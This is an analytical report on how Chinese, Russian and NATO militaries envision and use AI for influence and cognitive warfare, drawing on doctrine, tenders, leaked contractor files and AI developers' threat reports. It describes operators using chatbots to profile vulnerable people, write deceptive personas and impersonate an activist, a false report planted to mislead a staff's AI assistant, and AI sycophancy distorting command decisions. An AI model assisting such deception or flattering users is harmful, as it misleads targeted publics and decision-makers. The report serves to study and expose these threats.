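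Chinese, Russian and NATO writers all have reasons to use AI to study audiences as well as to address them. In the Chinese essays on "precision cognitive attacks", an attack starts with a profile of its target, and RAND found the PLA interested in combining big data with brain science for "cognitive modeling". Russian theorists need to know how an enemy staff reasons before they can design an information packet. On the NATO side, the alliance-accredited StratCom Centre of Excellence in Riga says PsyOps planners need to study the population, choose audiences, analyse them in detail and then assess whether the campaign worked. The centre's *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* identifies social marketing, the use of advertising methods for ends such as public health, as the closest civilian equivalent. Finlayson, Hoyle and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose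 semi-automated tools that would analyse data for such operations while people make the decisions.

The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* reports that experts at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences expect generative AI to produce material for influence campaigns and to undermine an adversary's morale. It adds that language models can combine different sources for intelligence analysis. The same model can do both, so a test of only how well it writes would miss its use in intelligence analysis.

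### A new kind of war, or a better tool

The sharpest contrast is between Chinese and Russian expectations of AI in general. Puranen and Kukkola found Chinese authors predicting a new form of war in which people and machines think together as a "hybrid intelligence". Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, for example, predict three phases in a 2021 book. In the first, which lasts until about 2030, AI takes over routine work such as intelligence analysis. In the second, around the 2050s, drones fight with less and less human control. In the third, which has no date, artificial general intelligence commands whole formations. Many Chinese authors also see a chance to overtake the United States, and think modernising even a small share of the PLA in this way might be enough.

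Russian authors mostly treat AI as an addition to what they already have, and in command they give it a supporting role. Some expect it to make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Puranen and Kukkola sum up the Russian view of AI as "just a tool – important, but not the defining element".

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Puranen and Kukkola list a revolutionary change in military power among the seven core assumptions of the Russian debate, so some Russian authors expect a transformation too. The Chinese sample includes whole books, which have more room for visions of the 2050s than the journal articles that make up most of the Russian sample. Chinese officers who call AI revolutionary are also partly repeating the approved view.

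The contrast affects which AI capabilities each side would think to ask for in influence operations. An author who expects a new kind of war has reason to imagine software that finds an audience, writes to it and adjusts to the replies. An author who already has a theory of deception is more likely to want help with its hardest step, predicting what the opponent will do.

### Ranked capabilities

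These lists rank capabilities first by how much each side's approach to influence depends on them, then by how often its authors connect them with AI. "Stated" means authors ask AI for the capability or expect AI to provide it. "Inferred" means their approach needs the capability, but they say little or nothing about getting it from AI. The order is a judgement, and another reader could reasonably swap neighbouring entries.

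For China:

1. Large numbers of believable personas that can hold long conversations (stated).
2. Profiling individuals and sorting crowds into small groups (stated).
3. Content tailored to each group, in language that does not sound foreign (stated).
4. Forged voices and video of political figures (stated).
5. Predicting how a particular leader would respond to a false report (inferred).

The first three entries support one another, since a persona needs an audience and a message that suits it. Forgeries rank lower because the bot networks described in the essays can work without them. The interest in cognitive modelling makes the last entry plausible, but being able to model how a person thinks doesn't mean knowing which lie to tell them.

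For Russia:

1. Modelling how an opponent reasons (inferred).
2. Supplying a premise that the opponent will accept and act on (inferred).
3. Creating confusion through the speed and volume of information (stated).
4. Monitoring and controlling Russia's own information space (stated).

This list is the least certain. Reflexive control requires the top two capabilities, but few Russian authors ask for AI that has them, and some deny that a program could copy a commander's thinking at all. If we counted only explicit requests, the bottom two entries would move to the top, and Russia would look much more interested in policing its own public than in deceiving foreign generals. Defence officials also described the effect of speed and volume as something AI could do to a society, which is as much evidence that they fear it as that they want it.

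For NATO:

1. Detecting and analysing hostile campaigns (stated).
2. Making sense of large amounts of conflicting information (stated).
3. Protecting the decisions of people and of the AI systems they use (stated).
4. Analysing audiences for NATO's own operations (stated).
5. Writing and adapting messages to adversary audiences (inferred).

The order for NATO depends on which texts one reads. NATO's chief scientist wants the means to detect and analyse attacks, and one current research activity covers AI-based assistance and automation alongside monitoring. Audience analysis would come first under approved doctrine, whose primary tenet is understanding and influencing behaviour. But under that doctrine staffs must analyse audiences, with no mention that AI should do it, so the proposals to use AI come from research centres. The last entry follows from NATO's permission to influence adversaries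 and from the officers' essays that call for more such influence.

### A false report in a crisis

In a hypothetical standoff, a general staff is deciding whether to mobilise. A report arrives that the opponent has begun to withdraw two brigades. The opponent invented the report, hoping the staff would wait another day. An AI assistant includes it in the morning summary, and the staff waits.

Russian theory fits this case best. The report is an information packet, and the staff freely chooses the delay that the opponent wanted. Thomas (2004) notes that the Soviet and Russian armed forces studied reflexive control particularly for tactical and operational use, in *maskirovka* (military deception) and disinformation. Russian officials would class the effect on the staff as information-psychological, and any hacking used to plant the report as information-technical. The difficulty is predicting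 how the staff will respond. A suspicious staff might take the reported withdrawal for a regrouping before an attack and mobilise at once.

In Chinese terms, the report travels through the information domain and does its damage in the cognitive domain. It would count as a cognitive domain operation, since Beauchamp-Mustafaga includes wartime decisions in the concept. The US Department of Defense likewise expects that the PLA could use digital influence operations in a crisis to deceive an adversary's decision-makers. The Washington Times (2023) describes a report on PLA research that gives a similar example, in which a chatbot imitates a senior official to confuse an adversary's forces. Still, this would be an unusual operation by the standards of the *PLA Daily*, whose essays mostly discuss mass audiences. A Chinese officer could also classify it under the older idea of informatised war,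 as a disruption of the enemy's flow of information.

NATO's term for the report would depend on who sent it. If NATO received it, its specialists would call it a cognitive attack on the "observe" step of the OODA loop and, because it misled the assistant, an attack on machine cognition too. If NATO sent it, the report would be deception, which has its own volume of doctrine. The idea that machines take part in decisions is already in approved doctrine, not only in essays about cognitive warfare. NATO describes the information environment as the place where "humans and automated systems" observe, orient, decide and act.

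An opponent could also delay the staff by casting doubt on a true report. Krewson gives the example of the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. Russian media, diplomats and networks of fake accounts suggested that someone might have staged the footage or carried out the attack to frame the Syrian government. Washington hesitated, dropped its plan for air strikes and accepted a deal brokered by Russia. Krewson regards this as a campaign to paralyse a decision, but the evidence doesn't fully support that reading. The deal itself gave Washington a reason to hold back, and Krewson acknowledges that the doubts drew on mistrust left by the false claims about Iraqi weapons. Still, the example shows that confusion may be more practical than a precise deception, because an attacker who only wants delay has much less to predict.

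The case also suggests that protecting decisions is not only a NATO concern. The journalist Liu Zhen reports that the *PLA Daily* has called "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong, a "severe threat" to command decisions. If the chief of staff were hoping for a withdrawal, a sycophantic assistant might give the false report too much prominence. According to Bendett, official Russian statements present military AI as a tool that analyses data for a human who makes the final decision. *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), from the American policy organisation SCSP, lists language models among the possible attack surfaces of the future cognitive domain. Any army that relies on such assistants has the same reason to protect them, whatever its theory of influence.

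### Real differences and differences of genre

Some apparent differences between the three come from the kinds of text people compare. Vavríková (2026), in *Shaping Strategic Decision-Making Without Force*, argues that NATO treats the information environment as a setting for operations, while Russia treats it as a permanent confrontation in which to shape an opponent's decisions. On this account, Russia can lead NATO members to deter themselves by changing how they see risks and costs. The study compares NATO doctrine with Russian state documents and also draws on Russian military theorists such as Gerasimov, but it does not use NATO's more outspoken officers in the same way.

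Russia and NATO differ less when only their official texts are compared. Russia's *Conceptual Views* describe activity in the information space in peace and war, and NATO applies information operations in "peace, crisis and conflict". NATO's doctrine favours degrading an adversary's will to contest and targeting the intellectual and moral sides of its fighting power, although Vavríková describes NATO's approach as aimed at stability, deterrence and resilience, and not at interfering with an opponent's decisions. Vavríková's claims about political control are better supported. NATO's military acts within a mandate that its members have agreed, whereas Russia's doctrine treats the whole information sphere, including what the public believes, as something for the state to regulate.

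The type of text also explains much of the contrast between a defensive NATO and its offensive rivals. China and Russia also present themselves as defenders in their official texts, and NATO officers openly call for offence in their essays.

China's interest in false personas is better supported, because it remains evident when only essays are compared. Several PLA authors want networks of invented people, while Krewson and Clarke, who are among the boldest NATO writers, want the alliance to speak mostly under its own name. This difference concerns what each side's writers will propose in public, which may not match what their governments do. Dates may also explain some of it, since most of the Chinese essays come from the excitement of ChatGPT's first year and the NATO ones were written two or three years later.

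Reflexive control also looks like a real difference, because Naganuma found no Chinese equivalent. Russia's apparent lack of interest in generative AI is much less certain, because the evidence for it dates from May 2023. Naganuma notes that Russia, like China, struggles with foreign languages in its information operations, so Russian operators have the same practical reason to want AI that writes fluently, even if their theorists never mention it.

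## Procurement notices and contractors' leaked files

Tenders are better evidence of what a military wants than officers' essays are, because a tender has to describe something that a company could build for the money. They don't show what the military ends up with. Researchers have collected thousands of Chinese tenders. The main Russian evidence is the leaked files of a contractor that works for the Kremlin, not the armed forces. The United States and NATO have drawn up wish lists and tenders, and NATO has awarded at least one contract.

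### What the PLA asks companies to build

In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests invite companies to bid for work, and the PLA seems to have hoped they would attract firms that had not worked for it before.

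The researchers picked out the AI-related requests from a larger set of procurement documents using a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model also translated each request into English and extracted the main details. They checked some of its output by hand, read a large subset of the requests themselves and went back to the Chinese text for their analysis. Their definition of "AI-related" was broad enough to include data labelling and hardware that might run AI, so most of the 9,000 requests have nothing to do with influence.

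The researchers did not count requests by task, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks at once, so the study doesn't show how many requests involved any given task. They also had only unclassified documents, and the PLA may well keep its most sensitive influence work out of public tenders. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because they considered them too sensitive, so anyone who wants to check a quotation has to write to them.

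In one request, the PLA asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" (deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). The system would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library. Operators could find a clip by describing what happens in it, swap the faces or heads of the people shown, and generate new scenes with speech. The PLA also asked for a deepfake detector made up of four models, with three sets of test data. Some of the forgeries may be meant for Chinese citizens, since one request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and another combined such systems with translating loudspeakers and drones for public address.

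Other requests were for tools to study people. The PLA asked for a language-model system to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets in depth. It also wanted a simulator for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away secrets or breaching security. Several software agents would imitate people in the simulator so that operators could look for weaknesses to exploit. Social engineering is usually part of hacking, but Probasco and colleagues include the request because the stolen information could help an influence operation. The PLA also asked for a platform to map people's online connections, then model how information spreads among them and how their opinions change.

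Most of the requests in the collection have fairly small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so the projects look like experiments. A company could demonstrate a face-swapping library in six months, but it would struggle to build a model of a foreign public and find out whether the model's predictions come true. The researchers do not know which projects produced anything that worked, or whether the PLA adopted any of them.

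Influence is also only one of many interests in the requests, which repeatedly deal with finding ships and submarines and countering American satellites. This fits Takagi's finding that *PLA Daily* essays discuss AI mostly in connection with the battlefield. Several requests are for systems that would read news and social media to forecast unrest and political tension abroad. Planted reports could mislead these systems, as they could a NATO officer's AI assistant.

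### The GoLaxy files

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of PDFs in Chinese. Goldstein pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first very sceptical (The Record, *The GoLaxy papers*). The 399 pages appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. An institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010 (Defense One, 2025). The two researchers have since published an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson).

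The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) gives the fullest independent account of the files, which the paper's reporters reviewed. In the files, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that follows political debates, profiles the people in them, and writes posts to support Beijing's views or answer its critics. The firm says it takes in 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, along with millions of posts from X and other platforms.

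GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. All those named in the files are Republicans, though the newspaper thinks it likely that the firm collected data on Democrats too. GoLaxy also says it tracks more than 2,000 American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump. The files do not show how detailed the profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them. A profile could be little more than the notes most embassies keep on where politicians stand, or it could be the basis for what Goldstein fears most, an invented online person designed to win the trust of one particular target. Goldstein says that ten years ago an analyst would sort people into groups using ten or twenty variables and consider that good enough.

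The files also describe GoLaxy's campaigns. When Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and sent out messages that played down opposition to the law. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's policies, apparently with little effect. A month before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters.

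GoLaxy denies having a bot network, doing psychological profiling, or working on Hong Kong or any election. It also denies being affiliated with any government body. That last denial is hard to believe, because its website named the Academy as its founder, and former American officials said US intelligence had confirmed its work for China's spy and security agencies. After the newspaper asked for comment, the company began removing references to its national security work from the site. The deletions suggest it wanted to hide its clients, but they aren't evidence that its product works.

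Nobody outside GoLaxy has shown that its GoPro system does what the company promises. The New York Times could not establish whether it can do all of it, how well the campaigns worked, or whether the system ever wrote and distributed propaganda automatically. American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. Goldstein and Benson's essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) republished, is much less cautious and presents GoLaxy as already running such operations with humanlike bots. The account from NATO's specialists is firmer still. Krewson writes that "the system recommended narratives" for the Taiwanese election, whereas The New York Times reports only that the company did.

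Most of the files are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Record describes the personas as running on DeepSeek, but the newspaper found DeepSeek on GoLaxy's website, as part of its public platform. The files are therefore weak evidence of what the company could do with today's models, which may be considerably more than it could do then.

### The Social Design Agency's reports to its client

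The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow public relations firm that helped run "Doppelgänger", a campaign that copied the websites of Western newspapers and inserted false stories. The United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned it. In 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the firm's files to German and Estonian journalists.

*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that the agency claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day, or 35,000 a day for each of the eight "commentators" in its records. Bots would have had to post nearly all of them. But Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied the files, found irregular timing in the agency's logs, typical of people working by hand. The logs may leave out the agency's bot farm, or somebody may have inflated the figure.

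The agency had good reason to exaggerate its impact. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), Rid argues that the operation's most important audience was the agency's client, the Russian presidential administration. Staff collected Western press coverage of the operation (one spreadsheet listed 163 reports) and made a promotional video that boasted of the exposure in its first sentence. Rid concluded that the agency claimed credit too carelessly for its claims to prove even that it had done what it said. The agency would also count its German project as a success if the far-right AfD party reached 20 per cent in the polls, so it could take credit for choices German voters made for their own reasons.

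Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), at Lund University, analysed the same leak in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and similarly found that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that the agency had used Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. A contractor's files are good evidence of what the client will pay for, but they don't reliably show what the work achieves.

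AI hardly appears in the 2024 files. Rid found one example, a June 2023 memo with instructions for staff to run memes through ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. Rid assumed the staff used AI for more than that.

A second leak of 73 files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, contains much more. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a plan called "Projects 2026", which includes an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany and a database for monitoring nearly 10,000 opinion leaders' accounts. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) adds that the database was to help operators place 2,000 social media messages, and that the German project aimed to "train" six AI platforms a month on edited articles. Another project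 would follow 100 French opposition politicians and republish 30 to 40 of their posts every day. This requires skill in choosing which posts to spread, but no AI writing, because the politicians have already written them.

Many of the files name no author, so it is often unclear whether the agency or the Kremlin drew up a plan. The files are probably genuine. Baker and Bengani used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed, and found working trackers for Britain and Germany like the French one. The agency still boasts about its results. One report claims 86 million views for a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought flats in Dubai for his mother, but attributes only 10 million of them to the project's own contractors. The journalists link the story to a different Russian operation, so it is unclear whose success the agency was reporting.

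Little of this resembles the reflexive control that Russian officers write about. The closest match is a plan, which needed no AI, to deface a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris and blame Ukrainians. The people who carried it out had to believe that a Ukrainian charity had hired them, so that they would sincerely tell the police so if they were caught.

### American and NATO requests

US Special Operations Command has asked for tools very similar to those GoLaxy advertises. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technology the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The command wants AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that would read online debate, reply to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments". The software should also examine the profiles of people who try to discredit American messages, and use that information to write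 messages aimed at them. The command also wants to test campaigns on software replicas of individuals and groups, and eventually on models of whole societies.

A spokesman told The Intercept that humans oversee all the command's AI tools and that its operations do not target Americans. William Marcellino of RAND argued that such systems are needed to counter Chinese and Russian ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied that offensive and defensive uses are inseparable, and warned that outsiders can hijack AI agents. An earlier wish list from the Joint Special Operations Command included fake internet users that neither people nor computers could detect, according to The Intercept (2024). NATO's boldest writers want the alliance to speak mostly under its own name, but part of the US military also wants to use false personas.

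NATO itself has moved closer to offence. In March 2026 Allied Command Transformation invited companies to compete in NATO's *Innovation Challenge 2026-1* (2026), on "Agentic AI for Cognitive Warfare". Washington Technology's *NATO wants AI that can get in the enemy’s head* (2026) reports that the aim is to influence how adversaries think, decide and act. The tool should find its own target audiences and adapt its approach in real time, according to a summary on the tender site SamSearch (2026). Demand for tools that write and adapt messages for adversaries is now stated, where before it had to be inferred. The challenge is still a contest, though, with up to ten entrants invited to pitch their ideas in Rennes that May.

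NATO is spending its money on monitoring. Its technology agency, the NCIA, planned to buy a service for collecting and analysing public and commercial data, at an estimated €11.7 million (NCIA (2024)). In February 2026 two companies, Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI, announced that the agency had chosen them to supply AI-enabled media monitoring, sentiment analysis and trend detection (ADS Advance's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI to deliver advanced IEAC to NATO* (2026)). This is probably the same purchase. A data platform would cost about another €5 million, with a contract expected in November 2026 (NCIA's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Data Platform* (2026)).

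The agency is also hiring firms to research audiences in every NATO member country (NCIA, *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Audience Research*, 2026). NATO describes the whole programme as the part of strategic communications concerned with understanding, which includes analysing target audiences and assessing effects (NATO, 2023).

### How far the purchases match the texts

| Capability | China | Russia | United States and NATO |
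|---|---|---|---|
| Invented online people | GoLaxy's claims, which it denies | Fake commenters, mostly run by hand | US wish list |
| Profiling and monitoring | PLA request; GoLaxy's profiles | Trackers already running; larger database planned | US wish list; NATO contract for monitoring |
| Simulating people or opinion | PLA requests | None in the leaked files | US wish list |
| Forged video or audio | PLA requests | AI videos planned, content unclear | US wish list |

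The PLA's requests only partly match what Chinese military writers propose. It has asked for profiling and forgeries, but none of the requests that CSET describes is for the idea those writers favour most, a large network of chatbots posing as ordinary people. The PLA could be buying one in secret or leaving that work to firms like GoLaxy, whose known clients are mainly intelligence and security agencies. The leaks confirm Russian interest in mass influence and in what chatbots say, but contain nothing about using AI to model enemy commanders. The closest thing to that is the American request for replicas of individuals. The contracts support the view that NATO puts detection and analysis first.

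Profiling appears in all three columns and simulation in two, although public discussion of AI propaganda focuses on fake text and video. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, an American essay on offensive information operations, argues that the choice of audience and moment matters as much as the content. Simulation could help with that choice. Suppose a planner has 20 draft messages, of which two would work on the intended audience (the numbers are invented). A message picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of working. If a simulation approves both good drafts and, by mistake, three bad ones, picking from those five raises the chance to 40 per cent without any improvement in the messages themselves.

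The gain disappears if the simulated people don't react as real ones would. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned The Intercept that planners who use AI to understand an unfamiliar country are likely to hear what they want to hear. A simulated public with that fault would approve all 20 drafts, so the planner would feel more confident but be back to a 10 per cent chance.

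## AI in observed influence campaigns

Tenders and leaked sales pitches show what buyers and sellers wanted, but outsiders learn how operators actually use AI mainly from detected campaigns, and each investigator sees a different part.

### How campaigns come to light

Social media companies look for accounts that behave alike, such as a group that one operator created in the same week. They can count views but rarely see how the posts were written. AI developers can read what an operator typed, often while the operator is still preparing the campaign. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the company can no longer observe an operation once it goes live. Some campaigns in developers' reports reached few people partly because the developer banned the operators early. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so they cannot be used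 to estimate how common such campaigns are.

Developers can't see an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Governments can intercept communications and may be able to name the unit responsible, but they publish when it suits them and often withhold the evidence. Academics and journalists work from public posts and website records, which others can check unless the platforms have deleted them. These groups tip each other off. OpenAI found one Russian campaign through Meta, and Anthropic found a Kenyan one through OpenAI, so two reports on the same campaign may not be independent.

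The campaigns that get caught may also be the clumsy ones. One Russian operator removed the dashes from an AI-written article to hide its origin and left garbled text on a Ghanaian news site. A more careful operator would have given investigators less to find. But a campaign so weak that nobody reads it may also escape notice, so the known cases may underrepresent both careful campaigns and ineffective ones.

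Developers usually rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (a single community on a single platform) to Category Six. Content that reaches mainstream media is in Category Four. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. In the findings below, the developers report no measurements of changed opinions.

Investigators seldom trace a campaign to a military. More often the sponsor is civilian or unknown. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ties the Chinese operations described here to the PLA. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes a Russian system of state media, intelligence services, contractors and volunteer hackers who often push the same story without being told to. But it also traces some activity to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, including that of XakNet Team, a supposedly independent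 hacker group.

### Chinese operations

In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a plan to post hostile comments, send politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, and stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

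The results were poor. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108. In another update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or less than 0.3 per cent, received over 300 shares or comments. The effort was large, with a claimed 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The user also described running open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on local machines for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI could not confirm this, but if it is true, developers will have seen only a small part of the work.

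Harassment may have worked better than persuasion. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. In one case, operators said they had provoked a critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted Hui's account, but OpenAI could not establish why. Harassment can silence a speaker without changing what the audience believes, so a test of persuasive writing would not detect the ability to do this.

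OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more groups of accounts. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, often with links to genuine news stories. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. The other group made cartoons about American tariffs, with instructions to show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI put the activity in Category One, and most posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opposition to data centres, but its finding that the campaign failed does little to serve that interest.

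The data centre group also planned long-lived Facebook personas that would post about daily life before turning to politics. This would address the fault Li Bicheng identified in 2019, that PLA posts were mechanical and easy to spot, but it would not by itself bring the accounts readers.

Anthropic found an operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria. An operator who spoke no Arabic extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to pick out people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. Claude then drafted approaches in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and checked, in the role of an expert, whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered money for information about Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Anthropic describes attempts to recruit people but no successes, and has low confidence that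 the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

This case comes closer to the "precision" PLA authors write about than any of the mass posting does. The operator chose people by their weaknesses, tailored the message to them and kept up a conversation. But the aim was to recruit a few informants, not to shift a population's views, and the operator needed Claude as much for its Arabic as for its persuasion.

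Taiwan's National Security Bureau publishes the largest counts of Chinese activity. In January 2025 it reported about 2.16 million pieces of "controversial" information for 2024, up from 1.33 million the year before, and about 28,000 suspicious accounts. In January 2026 it reported about 2.3 million pieces and more than 45,000 accounts for 2025. The number of accounts grew by about 60 per cent, but the number of pieces of information grew by only about 7 per cent. Operators may have kept more accounts in reserve, or the bureau may have become better at finding them. The bureau is an intelligence agency of the government that these campaigns target, and it decides what counts as controversial. Its figures help track effort, but they don't show how many Taiwanese read or believed the messages.

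### Russian operations

OpenAI concludes from one Russian campaign that an account's follower count mattered more to a tweet's reach than the AI writing. A user linked to Rybar, the pro-Kremlin blogging network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. The conclusion is reasonable, although the tweets were not identical, so this isn't a clean comparison.

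Other Russian operators had more success by using outlets that already had an audience. One used ChatGPT to write long articles on African politics, many of which appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operation's Facebook pages had few followers, but the planted articles put it at the low end of Category Four.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded by the Wagner Group. Anthropic links the operator to an influence unit that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in 2023. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and scored staff on their articles. It refused a request to help name real people as militants, which was meant to get the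 security forces to act against them. The station broadcast every day, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. RUSI had already concluded that Wagner's success in Africa depended on media people trusted, and in this case AI gave such an outlet more material to broadcast.

Anthropic also banned four people who used Claude to edit material for Russian state media. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, helped spread false claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to published material, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that had gone on air. Claude warned one state-media operator that claims were unverified, but the operator told it to remove the warnings and could have deleted them anyway.

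AI played a smaller part in the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed in August. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, but they stole most of the scholarship on the website from real academics to make the institute look authoritative. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and one on migration carried the name of an Australian food scientist. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Typical posts got few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

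Russian use of AI has grown most visibly in forged video. Microsoft's analysts counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network called Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. Bloomberg Big Take's *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026) links the network to the GRU, which makes it one of the few cases with a military sponsor. The network also pays influencers to spread its stories. The number of videos had doubled in a year, and X's system of user-written corrections flagged fewer than a fifth of nearly 200 identified fakes. These figures show that the videos are cheap to make and often go uncorrected, but not how many viewers believed them.

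A separate campaign, Operation Overload, spliced real news reports with false footage and a voice that closely matched the original journalist's. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects AI voice cloning (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Operators from Russia, China and other countries had also used Google's Gemini model to write articles and build tools, but by May the group had not found the resulting content online. It judged that none of this had given influence campaigns a "breakthrough" capability.

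### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on what AI adds to a real campaign comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in PNAS Nexus. It examines DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. In September 2023 the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' articles, so the researchers could compare its output before and after the change.

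After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from both periods to American adults and found that the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The operators therefore became more productive without losing quality. But because the researchers gave people the articles, the survey could not measure how many readers the site attracted on its own. The site's owners may also have changed other things at the same time, such as their budget or targets.

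The developers' cases fit this result. Anthropic repeatedly describes one person with a model doing work that would otherwise need a team. That helps a lot if a campaign is short of writers, but if nobody follows its accounts, the extra articles may go unread.

### Hired firms, exiles and the Iran war

Some of the most advanced uses of AI came from groups with no known link to a Chinese, Russian or NATO military. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that took different political sides, apparently depending on the client. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but drew very little response. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a system for Malaysian politics that combined millions of voter records with about 1,000 fake accounts and targeted all 222 constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Its dashboards recorded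 millions of views, many of which the company had faked. Anthropic found no evidence that either operation spread beyond its own network.

People linked to the Iranian exile group MEK came closest to the conversational bot that Chinese authors imagined in 2023. They had an AI agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI. They already trusted the activist, so the agent did not have to earn their trust. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

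During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, an operator at an Iranian propaganda institution used Claude to write in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. The wider network attributed false claims to RAND and two other American research institutes. Anthropic rated this operation and two related ones Category Three, but the channels where it saw the material already sympathised with the Guards. The operators called their work "cognitive warfare", although they worked for religious and cultural bodies, not the armed forces. Anthropic has not shown that any of these operations affected the war.

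### A covert American campaign

The clearest case of a campaign being attributed to a military concerns the United States. In *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), Reuters described how the US military used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine. A senior defence official acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged Chinese vaccines. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions, most of them created in the summer of 2020. The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it told Muslims that the vaccines might contain pork gelatine. The campaign ended in mid-2021.

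This was manipulation in the strict sense, since the accounts hid their sponsor and played on religious fears. The campaign predates ChatGPT, and Reuters did not report that AI wrote the posts. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, described a related network of covert pro-Western accounts that did use AI-generated profile photos. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and most posts received no more than a handful of likes, so the network failed to find an audience by the standard applied to the Chinese campaigns.

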